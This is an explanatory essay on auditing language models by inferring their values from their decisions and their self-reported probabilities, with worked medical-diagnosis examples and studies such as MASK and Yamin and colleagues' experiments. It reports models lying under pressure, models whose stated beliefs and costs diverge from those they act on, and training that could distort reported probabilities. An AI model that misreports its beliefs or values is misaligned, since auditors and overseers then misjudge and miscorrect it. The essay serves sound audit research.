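# Using a model's own stated beliefs as the yardstick for judging its choices

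## What does it mean to judge a model's choices by its own stated beliefs?

Large language models now make or support decisions in medicine, finance and law, where nobody knows the outcome in advance. Such a decision depends on both how likely the model thinks each outcome is and how much it cares about each one, so an auditor can't work out the model's values from its decisions alone. One remedy is to use the model's own stated beliefs as the yardstick. The auditor asks the model how likely each outcome is, records its decision, and works out which values would make that decision sensible for someone who held those beliefs.

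Suppose a model reads a patient's record, puts the chance of a certain illness at 20%, and advises against a test. The two possible errors are leaving a sick patient untested and testing a healthy one. If an unnecessary test does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does *r* units, skipping the test has an expected harm of 0.20 × *r*, and testing has an expected harm of 0.80 × 1. Skipping does less expected harm only if *r* is below 4. An auditor who accepts the 20% will therefore conclude that the model treats a missed illness as less than four times as bad as an unnecessary test, which is worrying if the illness is a cancer and the test is a blood sample.

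Suppose, though, that the model said 20% but decided as if the chance were 2%. Then the expected harm is 0.02 × *r* from skipping and 0.98 from testing, so skipping is the better choice for any *r* below 49. The model could consider a missed illness forty times as bad as a wasted test and still have good reason to skip this one. The auditor's limit on *r* therefore changes by a factor of twelve, even though the patient, the advice and the stated number are the same as before.

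A few terms make this easier to discuss. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The reported belief is the probability or answer that a model gives when someone asks what it believes (20% here). The acted-on belief is the credence that would best explain its choices (2% in the second version of the story). Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the decision maker's lights, so a cost is a negative utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the credence in the state of the world that would bring it. With *p* for the credence that the patient is ill,

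EU(test) = *p* × *u*(test, ill) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(test, healthy),

and likewise for not testing. An agent that maximises expected utility takes whichever action scores higher. The number *r* is the cost ratio: how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It fixes a decision threshold, the credence above which the agent switches from skipping to testing, which in this simple case is 1/(*r* + 1). A doctor for whom *r* is 10 tests everyone above about 9%, and so tests at 20% but not at 2%.

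### Asking for a probability

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models short patient profiles from an American health survey and asked for the probability that each patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or hypertension and a body mass index of 24.4. The model had to reason first and then write a number between 0 and 1 on a new line, in a fixed format. In another prompt, the model was given the same profile and had to recommend either for or against screening.

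Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask a model for its belief and its choice in separate context windows, so that it sees no trace of one request while answering the other. They do this because, in experiments on people, asking for a belief can change what the person does next. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, on the assumption that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues think any such assumption about a model's utility is hard to justify, and that an experimenter would struggle to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. An auditor therefore needs some other reason to rely on a model's stated 20%.

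### Three uses of the yardstick

The patient example is a case of inferring values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four models on four diagnostic tasks, including diabetes and structural heart disease. They collected each model's probability and, separately, its decision (ill, not ill, or defer), then searched for the costs that best explained the decisions. They needed the model's own probability rather than the true one because different costs can explain the same decision under different probabilities. If 20% of such patients have the illness but the model sincerely believes the figure is 2%, an auditor who uses the true figure will report that the model gives little weight to missing an illness. Its developers will then try to correct its values when the problem is its medical knowledge.

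Other researchers want to know whether a model's choices are rational in the narrow sense of being good choices given its own beliefs. Someone who carries an umbrella all day because of a mistaken forecast has done nothing irrational, and scoring a model's choices against the truth would similarly confuse ignorance with bad reasoning. Yamin and colleagues therefore distinguish three probabilities: the true one, the subjective one that the agent holds, and the elicited one that it states. They then ask whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the elicited probability as its real belief and still act as the model did. For example, a medical assistant that stops asking a patient follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the user. These faults need different fixes, and a developer can tell them apart only by knowing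 the probability the assistant actually uses to decide.

A model's stated beliefs also help determine whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They define inaccuracy as believing something false. They give the model a motive to misstate a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. The belief is usually a plain answer rather than a probability. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and do not count a lie.

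Truth is the wrong standard for judging whether a model lied. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is mistaken, and under the definition above, a model could lie by saying something true if it believed the statement was false and meant to mislead. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). However, they did not check whether the models intended to mislead. They inferred intent from the scenarios, which they wrote so that a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody.

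### Calibration and stated values are different matters

Much of the research on models' probabilities concerns calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% turn out true. Measuring calibration does not involve the model's choices. A model can sincerely report a badly calibrated probability. Suppose it says a patient has a 2% chance of being ill, believes this and acts on it. Its choices then give an auditor a sound basis for inferring its values, even if a fifth of such patients are ill.

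Good calibration does not guarantee sincerity. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) relays a warning from researchers who train models to express uncertainty that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Yamin and colleagues raise the possibility that training could instead teach a model to state distorted probabilities while leaving the quantities that govern its decisions unchanged. An excellent forecasting record is thus weak evidence that the model acts on its forecasts.

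An auditor can also compare a model's stated values with its actions, which in the simplest case requires no probabilities. If a model says that it would never flatter a user about bad work, the auditor can count how often it does. Probabilities are needed when the outcomes are uncertain. Yamin and colleagues asked models to name their own cost ratios, then checked whether those costs, combined with the models' reported probabilities, matched their decisions. For GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, the self-described costs matched 24% of decisions, against 82% for the costs that the researchers had inferred. The comparison favors the inferred costs, since the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but the gap is wide enough that few auditors would want to rely on the model's description of its values without checking it. They might reasonably ask why they should trust its description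 of its beliefs any more readily. Answering that requires evidence about belief reports in particular, because a model could be good at one kind of self-description and poor at the other.

### Does a model have credences to report?

All of this assumes there is a belief for the report to match. Philosophers disagree about whether there is, and their disagreement affects some of the three uses more than others.

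Interpretationism is the position that attributes beliefs most readily. Smolin and Wilder use the definition in Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. One objection is that this test is too easy to pass. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the thermometer, which some pure versions of the view might credit with beliefs. Interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett answer that the attribution counts only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this stricter test because its reading can be explained without beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing*, language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, pass it, and every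 viable interpretationist theory gives them beliefs and desires.

The interpretationist view poses a problem for an auditor because it gives the model's report no special authority. Answering "how likely is it?" is just one more thing the model does. If a credence of 2% predicts the model's referrals, test orders and bets better than 20% does, then the model believes 2%, whatever it said. An auditor can still infer the model's values, using the belief it acts on as the standard and its report as evidence of that belief. An auditor can also still tell lies from mistakes, since a lie is a statement that conflicts with the belief that predicts the rest of the model's conduct. Testing for rationality is more awkward, because the definition of belief already assumes a good deal of it. A system whose choices were chaotic would have no beliefs to misuse. Moderate lapses remain testable, because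 the definition's "well enough" leaves room for them.

Some accounts define a model's beliefs by its answers alone. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that, in behavioural terms, a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when directly asked. MASK's working definition is similar but adds the condition that nobody is pressing the model to deceive. Such a definition is enough for the lie test, but it is not a safe basis for inferring values, because a model might affirm 20% every time it is asked, never use that figure in a decision, and still count as believing it. Ward and colleagues call question-answering a narrow window into a model's beliefs.

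On an older and more demanding view, credences are real mental states that, together with utilities, cause behaviour. Keeling and Street contrast this with the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a theorist constructs credences from an agent's preferences, provided that those preferences obey certain axioms. They argue that scientists who attribute confidence to language models must mean real mental states, because the evidence these scientists offer is stated confidence and the frequency of answers, whereas credences of Savage's kind would call for evidence of consistent choices. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. If models have such states and report them, all three uses apply fully, and saying that a model lied means roughly what it means to say that a person lied. If models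 have no such states, there is no credence that a report could match or misrepresent.

Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that these states exist. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the model carries information about truth. That information might not amount to belief, though, and even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. They set aside models' own reports of confidence, because models are trained to mimic human language, and humans talk about how sure they are.

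Their second doubt concerns measurement, and it would stand even if models did have credences. Researchers have three main ways of measuring a model's confidence:

- They ask for a number. The model produces text by random sampling, so any single figure is one draw from several that it might have given.
- They repeat a question and count. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, its confidence is supposedly about 95%. But the count depends on sampling settings that the user controls, and these can make the answers more or less uniform at will. Neutral settings remove the distortion without explaining why the frequencies should track a credence.
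- They read the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". That probability belongs to a word and not to a claim. "Sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the claim, nobody knows how to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably", and rewording the question changes the figures.

The easiest objection to answer is that a model's reports vary, since an auditor can ask repeatedly and average the answers. When Yamin and colleagues averaged five reports per case, their estimated cost ratios changed by less than 2%. It is harder to show that a model's reports reflect how strongly it believes something. Smolin and Wilder later found that strong models' reports predict their decisions, which makes some link likely, but they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

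If the sceptics about measurement are right, inferring a model's values is the method most affected, because the arithmetic still produces a cost ratio, with no sign that it is wrong. Checking choices against reports still measures whether the two kinds of output are consistent, but a mismatch no longer shows which of them expresses the belief. The lie test shows only that a model answers differently under pressure, which is still worth knowing about any product people rely on.

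More radical doubts are about the words themselves. One tradition compares language models to photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit content without creating any. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a version of this view but argue that novel references in models' text pose a problem for it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that the outputs have no literal meaning because meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. If so, a model's stated 20% would report nothing, and the model could not lie. But the paper also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs, so an auditor could still treat the 20% as an instrument reading and test how well it predicts the model's next decision.

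Many researchers would rather continue their work than settle these questions. The philosopher David Chalmers gives them a way to do so in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really is one. All three uses still work with quasi-beliefs in place of beliefs, although "quasi-lie" implies less blame than "lie".

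Chalmers also ties these states to the thread of a conversation, not to the model as a whole, so a model's "own beliefs" may differ between conversations. On his account, an auditor who asks for the probability in one window and watches the decision in another may be dealing with two believers that share one set of weights. To measure how much such believers can differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, and then drew five probabilities from each passage. Around half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from which passage the model was continuing. Reports from one passage still predicted decisions made after another, but usually less well than reports from the same passage did. Using separate windows keeps the question from influencing the choice, but it also means that the 20%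 and the decision not to test may come from different trains of thought.

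## Why do choices alone not show what a model values?

Suppose the auditor never asks for a probability and only watches what the model does. Write *p* for its credence that a patient is ill, *M* for the cost of a missed illness and *F* for the cost of a false alarm. A model that minimises expected harm tests the patient when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*.

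The left side is the odds of illness, so a credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The right side is one divided by the cost ratio *r*.

With enough patient records, the auditor might find exactly where the model switches. Perhaps it starts testing people of a certain age once their blood pressure passes a certain level. But that gives the switch point as a blood pressure, and the inequality is about credence. If the model's credence at that point is 10%, it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 25%, a miss is three times as bad, and if it is 50%, the two errors are equally bad. Each of these pairings of belief and value predicts the same decision for every patient, so more records of the same kind would not show which is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

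### What a false report does

Asking the model for its credence at the switching point solves the problem if the answer is right. But suppose the odds it reports are always *k* times the odds it acts on. It switches when the odds it acts on equal *F*/*M*, and at that point it reports odds of *k* × *F*/*M*. An auditor who believes the report will therefore estimate a ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost that is *k* times too high, and a value of *r* that is *k* times too low.

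A model for which a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm tests everyone for whom its true credence in illness is above 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If it reports that 10% as 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, it overstates the odds by a factor *k* of 3, and the auditor concludes that a miss is only three times worse. The records do not reveal the error, because the model tests everyone for whom it reports more than 25% and nobody for whom it reports less, just as a sincere agent with a cost ratio of 3 would. A developer who wanted a ratio of 9 might then retrain the model until the audit showed 9, but the real ratio would then be 27 and the model would be testing people with a 4% chance of illness.

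Random errors distort the estimates much less than a consistent bias does. Yamin and colleagues added noise to the probabilities they had collected from their four models and re-estimated the costs. Noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. If every report had overstated the odds by 10%, the ratio of false-alarm cost to miss cost would have been 10% too high, and collecting more cases would not have corrected it. The noise test can't rule out such a bias because it starts from the original reports.

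### Recovering beliefs and values together

A richer set of choices can show more about what an agent values, at least if the agent is ideally rational. In *Truth and probability* (written in 1926, reprinted in 2016), the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure degrees of belief by the bets people accept. Whether someone accepts a bet depends on both how much they want the prize and how likely they think they are to win it, so he had to separate the two.

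According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the person. "The coin will land heads" is usually one. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a book, but doesn't mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the book, or the other way round. Then they must think heads and tails equally likely.

We can then use the coin to measure utilities. Suppose the person is indifferent between a bet that pays outcome 1 on heads and outcome 4 on tails, and a bet that pays outcome 2 on heads and outcome 3 on tails. *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (MacBride and Marion, 2019) shows that the probabilities of one half cancel, leaving *U*₁ + *U*₄ = *U*₂ + *U*₃. The step in value from 2 to 1 therefore equals the step from 4 to 3. Enough such comparisons produce a scale on which, say, the book scores 0, a dinner 25 and the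 holiday 100.

The last step is to work out the person's beliefs. Suppose a bet gives them the holiday if a particular candidate wins an election and the book otherwise. If they are indifferent between this bet and the dinner for certain, their credence that the candidate will win is 25/100.

Savage's method, published in 1954, starts from a person's ranking of every possible action and recovers both utilities and credences. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that Savage's axioms do not require the credences to be accurate. He also describes the data the method needs as a thought experiment, because no one can observe one person choosing from so many sets of options. A language model can be tested for longer than a person, so an auditor could give it many thousands of choices.

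Even then, Savage's method needs prizes that are worth the same whatever happens. An umbrella is worth more if it rains, so a person who prefers to win one if it rains may just want to stay dry. Once values can depend on the state of the world, the factor *k* returns. Multiplying the odds of illness by three and dividing everything at stake when the patient is ill by three leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. A credence of 10% with a miss nine times as bad therefore leads to the same choices as a credence of 25% with a miss three times as bad, in every decision and not just the decision to test. To tell them apart, the auditor would need a prize that matters equally to the model whether the patient is ill or healthy. Money roughly works for people, but it is unclear what would work for a model.

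### Agents that are not rational

Ramsey and Savage also assume that the agent chooses well given what it believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all its biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent will do in every situation, any reward function still fits, because some planner would turn it into that behaviour. If a model skips tests, for example, it may be trying to catch illnesses and choosing badly, or it may be missing them on purpose.

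When several explanations fit the same choices, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual approach of preferring the simplest one makes matters worse. One very simple explanation is that the agent wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another is that it gets a reward of 1 for whichever action it takes in each situation, and greedily collects it. Either account is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour, whereas a believable account of a person's goals and biases is longer. An account with exactly the opposite goals, and a planner that works against them, is about as simple as the believable one. This part of the argument is not fully rigorous, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in some contrived languages.

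They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's goals or planning that observation can't supply. Yamin and colleagues, for example, assume that a model's utility can depend on its action and the patient's true condition, but not on the record it has read. Without that restriction, an auditor could explain any decision by saying that the model prefers to make that decision when it reads that record, without attributing to it any beliefs about the illness.

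The argument still applies when an auditor asks the model for its beliefs, because the model's answers are behaviour too. An auditor who uses them assumes something about how they relate to the model's beliefs. That assumption need not be arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many assumptions of this kind.

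### Measuring expectations instead of assuming them

Economists long dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations were correct. Manski thinks this is usually implausible. A school leaver trying to work out what a degree is worth faces the same problem as a labour economist, and labour economists disagree with one another about the answer.

A wrong assumption about what people believe can badly distort the values a researcher infers from their choices. If young people ignore their ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider ability may conclude that they don't care how much education pays.

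Manski's other example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that people value fairness, but a purely selfish proposer could also offer half. Suppose the sum is $10 and the selfish proposer thinks that an offer of *c* dollars has a *c*/(10 − *c*) chance of acceptance, rising to certainty at $5. The expected gain is (10 − *c*) × *c*/(10 − *c*), which equals *c*, so the proposer does best by offering $5. Manski combines two sets of values, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three sets of expectations, and four of the six resulting proposers offer an even split.

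Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and analyse the answers together with their choices. Economists have done this in surveys since the early 1990s, asking about losing a job, future income and the stock market. For most of his article, Manski assumes that the answers describe what people believe. Experimental economists have tried to ensure this by paying for honest answers, and have tested it by comparing the answers with people's behaviour.

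### Paying for honest answers

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probability they reported and what happened. It is proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting their true credence. The most common one is the quadratic rule, which Schotter and Trevino (2013) describe in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*. In one version, a forecaster who reports *q* receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *q*² dollars if it doesn't.

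Suppose a doctor's true credence that a patient is ill is 10%. Reporting 10% pays $0.19 if the patient is ill and $0.99 if not, for an expected payment of 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.99 = $0.91. Reporting 25% pays about $0.44 or $0.94, for an expected payment of about $0.89. In general, a false report lowers the expected payment by the square of the difference between the report and the true credence, so honesty always pays best, but the penalty for a small misstatement is tiny. Here, reporting 25% instead of 10% changes the inferred cost ratio by a factor of three and lowers the doctor's expected payment by about two cents.

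The rule also assumes that the forecaster is indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50%, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. The economists Hossain and Okui avoid this problem by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so the forecaster only has to prefer a better chance of winning. Schotter and Trevino report that this version brought people's answers closer to the known probabilities, especially among those who disliked risk.

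Neither version works properly if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event. Suppose the payment is worth *m* times as much to the doctor when the patient is ill. The best report then satisfies

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *m* × *p* / (1 − *p*),

so the doctor multiplies the true odds by *m*. With *m* equal to 3, a credence of 10% becomes a report of 25%. A proper scoring rule can therefore produce exactly the constant bias that misleads an auditor.

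### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) found that players acted on their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. They had 28 students play a simple game 60 times, each against the same opponent. Both players chose red or green, and their winnings always added up to the same total. Before each round, they wrote down how likely the opponent was to choose each colour, and were paid for these forecasts under the quadratic rule. About 75% of their choices were best responses to their stated beliefs, meaning no other choice had a higher expected payoff under those beliefs, compared with 50% for random choices. Beliefs calculated from the opponent's past moves accounted for only about 55% of choices, even though an average of those moves forecast the opponent slightly better than the players did.

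Other experiments found a weaker connection between stated beliefs and choices. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) gave people 14 games, each played once, with three options per player. In almost half the games, on average, people's choices were not the best response to their own stated beliefs. Even allowing for careless errors, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs produced both the statements and the choices. People credited their opponents with more strategic thinking when they stated beliefs than when they made choices.

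Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, tried to make a similar task easier by using single-digit payoffs and asking his 80 subjects how many of ten opponents would pick each option, instead of asking for a probability. The rate of best responses to stated beliefs rose to 73% across ten games, but it was only 47.5% and 55% in the two games that players could not solve by ruling out bad options one at a time. Schotter and Trevino give slightly lower rates for the version he published in 2009, 69.4% in games where the total winnings were fixed and 64.9% where they varied. Choosing at random among the three options would give about 33%.

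Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list consistency rates from 52% to 89% across seven studies. They suggest that a person who is unsure of a probability has no single figure in mind and draws a new one each time they need it. The figure they act on may therefore differ from the figure they report, even though they are honest both times. In one of their experiments, they asked people for the same probabilities again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and often got different answers. People whose beliefs were more uncertain also acted against their stated beliefs more often.

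The reason for the mismatch matters for inferring values. If Wolff and Folli are right, much of the mismatch is noise, which averaging can reduce. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found a consistent difference between two ways of thinking about a game, and averaging would preserve that difference. There is also some evidence that asking people for their beliefs affects their choices. In *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2009), paying for forecasts changed how some people played in the early rounds, and beliefs estimated from opponents' past actions could predict choices better than the stated ones.

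### Why the method carries over poorly to models

The economists had an advantage over an auditor because they set the payoffs. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, a player in one of the two roles earns more on average by choosing green whenever the chance that the opponent will choose green is above 40%. If such players had reported triple the odds they believed, they would have kept choosing red while reporting chances of 50% or 60%, and the researchers would have seen the contradiction. The auditor of a medical model does not know where the threshold should be, because it depends on the relative weight the model gives to each kind of error, which is what the audit is meant to find. The same bias in the model's reports would therefore look to the auditor like a different set of values.

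Money also gave the players a reason to report honestly, but promising a model payment in a prompt may not do the same. A developer could instead train the model with a scoring rule that gives more reward to reports closer to the outcome. This would encourage accurate reports, but it wouldn't make the model use them when deciding whom to test. Unequal weights could also distort the reports. If a developer who wanted a cautious model penalised errors about sick patients three times as heavily as errors about healthy ones, the best-scoring report for a patient with a 10% chance of illness would be 25%.

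## How does an audit infer values from choices and reported probabilities?

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its highest and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The patients for the first two came from hospital records and an American health survey. For the two childhood conditions, clinicians had written Bayesian networks, which model how symptoms and conditions depend on one another. The researchers could calculate a reference probability for every patient, so they could also see what happened when they gave a model that probability.

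### From two prompts to a cost ratio

In the belief prompt, the auditor describes a patient and asks the model for the probability that the patient has the condition, as one number for "No" and one for "Yes". In a separate context window, the model reads the same description and answers whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. If it says it can't decide, the auditor counts that as deferring. For each patient, the auditor then has a reported probability *p* and one of three actions: diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer.

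Next, the auditor writes down what each action would cost. *M* and *F* are again the costs of a missed illness and a false alarm. Let *D* be the cost of deferring, and let a correct diagnosis cost nothing. The expected costs are then

*L*(ill) = (1 − *p*) × *F*

*L*(healthy) = *p* × *M*

*L*(defer) = *D*.

A perfectly consistent agent would always take the cheapest action. Real models are less regular, so Yamin and colleagues use a logit model, the standard tool in economics for choices with some randomness in them. It makes cheaper actions more likely without making them certain:

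Pr(*a*) = exp(−*L*(*a*)) / [exp(−*L*(ill)) + exp(−*L*(healthy)) + exp(−*L*(defer))].

A computer then searches for the values of *M*, *F* and *D* that make the observed decisions most probable.

Under this formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies equals the difference between their expected costs, so a small example can be solved by hand. Suppose a model reports a probability of 20% for each of a hundred patients and 40% for each of another hundred, and decides as follows.

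| Reported probability | Ill | Healthy | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | 26 | 48 |
| 40% | 42 | 6 | 52 |

At 20%, the model chooses "ill" and "healthy" equally often, so they must have the same expected loss: 0.8 × *F* = 0.2 × *M*. A miss is therefore four times as bad as a false alarm. At 40%, it chooses "ill" seven times as often as "healthy", and the logarithm of 7 is about 1.95. This must equal the difference in expected loss, 0.4 × *M* − 0.6 × *F*. Substituting 4 × *F* for *M* reduces that difference to *F*, so *F* is about 2 and *M* about 8. At 20%, the model defers 48 times for every 26 diagnoses of illness. The logarithm of that ratio is about 0.6, so the loss from deferring must be about 0.6 less than the 1.6 expected from diagnosing illness, which makes *D* about 1. The values *F* = 2, *M* = 8 and *D* = 1 reproduce all six counts to the nearest patient.

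Only the ratios between the costs show the model's priorities. Costs of 4, 16 and 2 would describe an agent with the same priorities that departed from them at random less often. Yamin and colleagues fix the amount of randomness in the formula by convention, so the overall size of the fitted costs reflects how consistently the model follows its priorities. They report *M*/*F*, the cost ratio *r* of the earlier sections, and *D*/*F*.

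### How well the fitted costs describe the models

To test the fit, the researchers remove the randomness and work out which action has the lowest expected cost for each patient, given the reported probability and the fitted costs. They then count how often the model took that action. This is a demanding test. With costs of 2, 8 and 1, an agent should rule out illness below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between, so it should defer for all two hundred patients in the example. The model deferred for a hundred of them, so it would score 50%, even though the logit formula describes its behaviour almost perfectly.

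The percentages below are shares of decisions that matched. For the last two columns, the researchers put a probability in the decision prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted, own probability supplied | Fitted, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
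| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The fitted costs did better than the self-described ones for every model, but only by six points for Llama. That margin shrank to one point when Llama saw the individual patient before naming its costs. The models' own descriptions usually gave misses more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions did.

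The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. The model is told to help design a clinical decision support system and to state what the relative costs "should be", which is a request for a recommendation. A doctor might sincerely say that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm but, out of habit, treat it as only four times as bad. A mismatch shows that the model's decisions don't follow the costs it recommends, which matters to anyone relying on those decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the model misdescribes its own behaviour.

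Fitted costs can also match almost every decision and still give a poor estimate of *M*/*F*. On the diabetes cases, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions by GPT-5 at its minimal setting, and the self-described costs matched none. A split that extreme can arise when a model gives nearly every patient the same answer. Yamin and colleagues report that several models almost always deferred in some settings, and the fit then put the cost of deferral near zero. *M*/*F* is hard to estimate from such decisions because the model almost never chose between risking a miss and risking a false alarm.

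The results with a supplied probability are harder to explain. If a model already bases its decisions on the probability it reports, repeating that number in the prompt should change little. But GPT-5 at its high setting went from a 75% match to a perfect match. Models also deferred less often, and the fitted penalties changed as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

The models may have first based their decisions on some other assessment of the patient, which the supplied probability then replaced. Or the probability may have changed the task, so that a model that had been weighing symptoms began to apply a cut-off. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models' policies depend on whether the prompt states uncertainty explicitly. A hospital whose software doesn't show the model a probability should therefore look at the costs fitted without one, even though the costs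 fitted with one describe the model's decisions more neatly.

### Predicting the effect of new instructions

If the fitted costs describe something real, they should help predict what happens when someone tries to change them. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, then fitted the costs again from the models' new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved towards the requested values, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases at its high setting and 25% at its minimal setting, and DeepSeek's did so more often than GPT-5's at either setting.

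An auditor can also forecast how much each instruction would help. Suppose a model's decisions imply a cost ratio of 4 and a hospital wants 20. The auditor can simulate an agent with the model's reported probabilities and a ratio of 20, see which patients would get a different diagnosis, and use the patients' true conditions and the hospital's costs to calculate how much less harm would result. Across models, domains and requested costs, the forecast improvements correlated at 0.56 with the actual ones. An auditor could use forecasts of that quality to choose which models to work on first, but would still need to test the result.

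The correlation rose to 0.91 when the simulation used the costs fitted after the instruction. Because this simulation relies on the decisions it is meant to predict, its result isn't a forecast. But it suggests that the real forecasts missed because the models' decisions only partly reflected the costs they were given.

The researchers failed to predict how much correcting a model's beliefs would help. They supplied the true probabilities and predicted the improvement by assuming that the model's costs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so the patients and models that should have gained most tended to gain slightly less. When the researchers let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75, though this again relied on hindsight. The method requires separating a model's beliefs from its values, but in this experiment a prompt that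 should have changed only the beliefs also changed the apparent values.

### What the robustness checks leave out

Yamin and colleagues added noise to the reports and averaged five of them. They also tried a different belief prompt, which listed the penalty for each error before asking for the probability. A careful forecaster should ignore those penalties, because how bad it is to miss an illness doesn't affect whether the patient has it.

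Stating the costs had some effect on the models' reported probabilities. Llama's probabilities typically differed by about 0.10 when it answered the ordinary prompt repeatedly, but by 0.22 between prompts with and without costs. For DeepSeek the figures were 0.09 and 0.16, and GPT-5's probabilities changed less. The resulting estimates of *M*/*F* changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for most models and by about 0.6 for Llama. Yamin and colleagues used the ordinary prompt for their main results because it also did better, for every model except Llama, on one of the validity tests from their earlier paper.

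Like the noise test, the other two checks would fail to detect a bias that all the reports share, because an average of five inflated numbers is still inflated and two prompts can produce the same exaggeration. The option to defer can make the error in the cost ratio larger than it would be with only two actions. Suppose the model with costs of 2 for a false alarm, 8 for a miss and 1 for deferring always reports three times the odds it acts on. It starts deferring at 12.5% and diagnosing illness at 50%, but the auditor sees reported probabilities of 30% and 75% at those points. The auditor therefore calculates that the cost of deferring is 0.30 times that of a miss and 0.25 times that of a false alarm. This implies that the model weights a miss slightly less than a false alarm, when it actually weights a miss four times as heavily.

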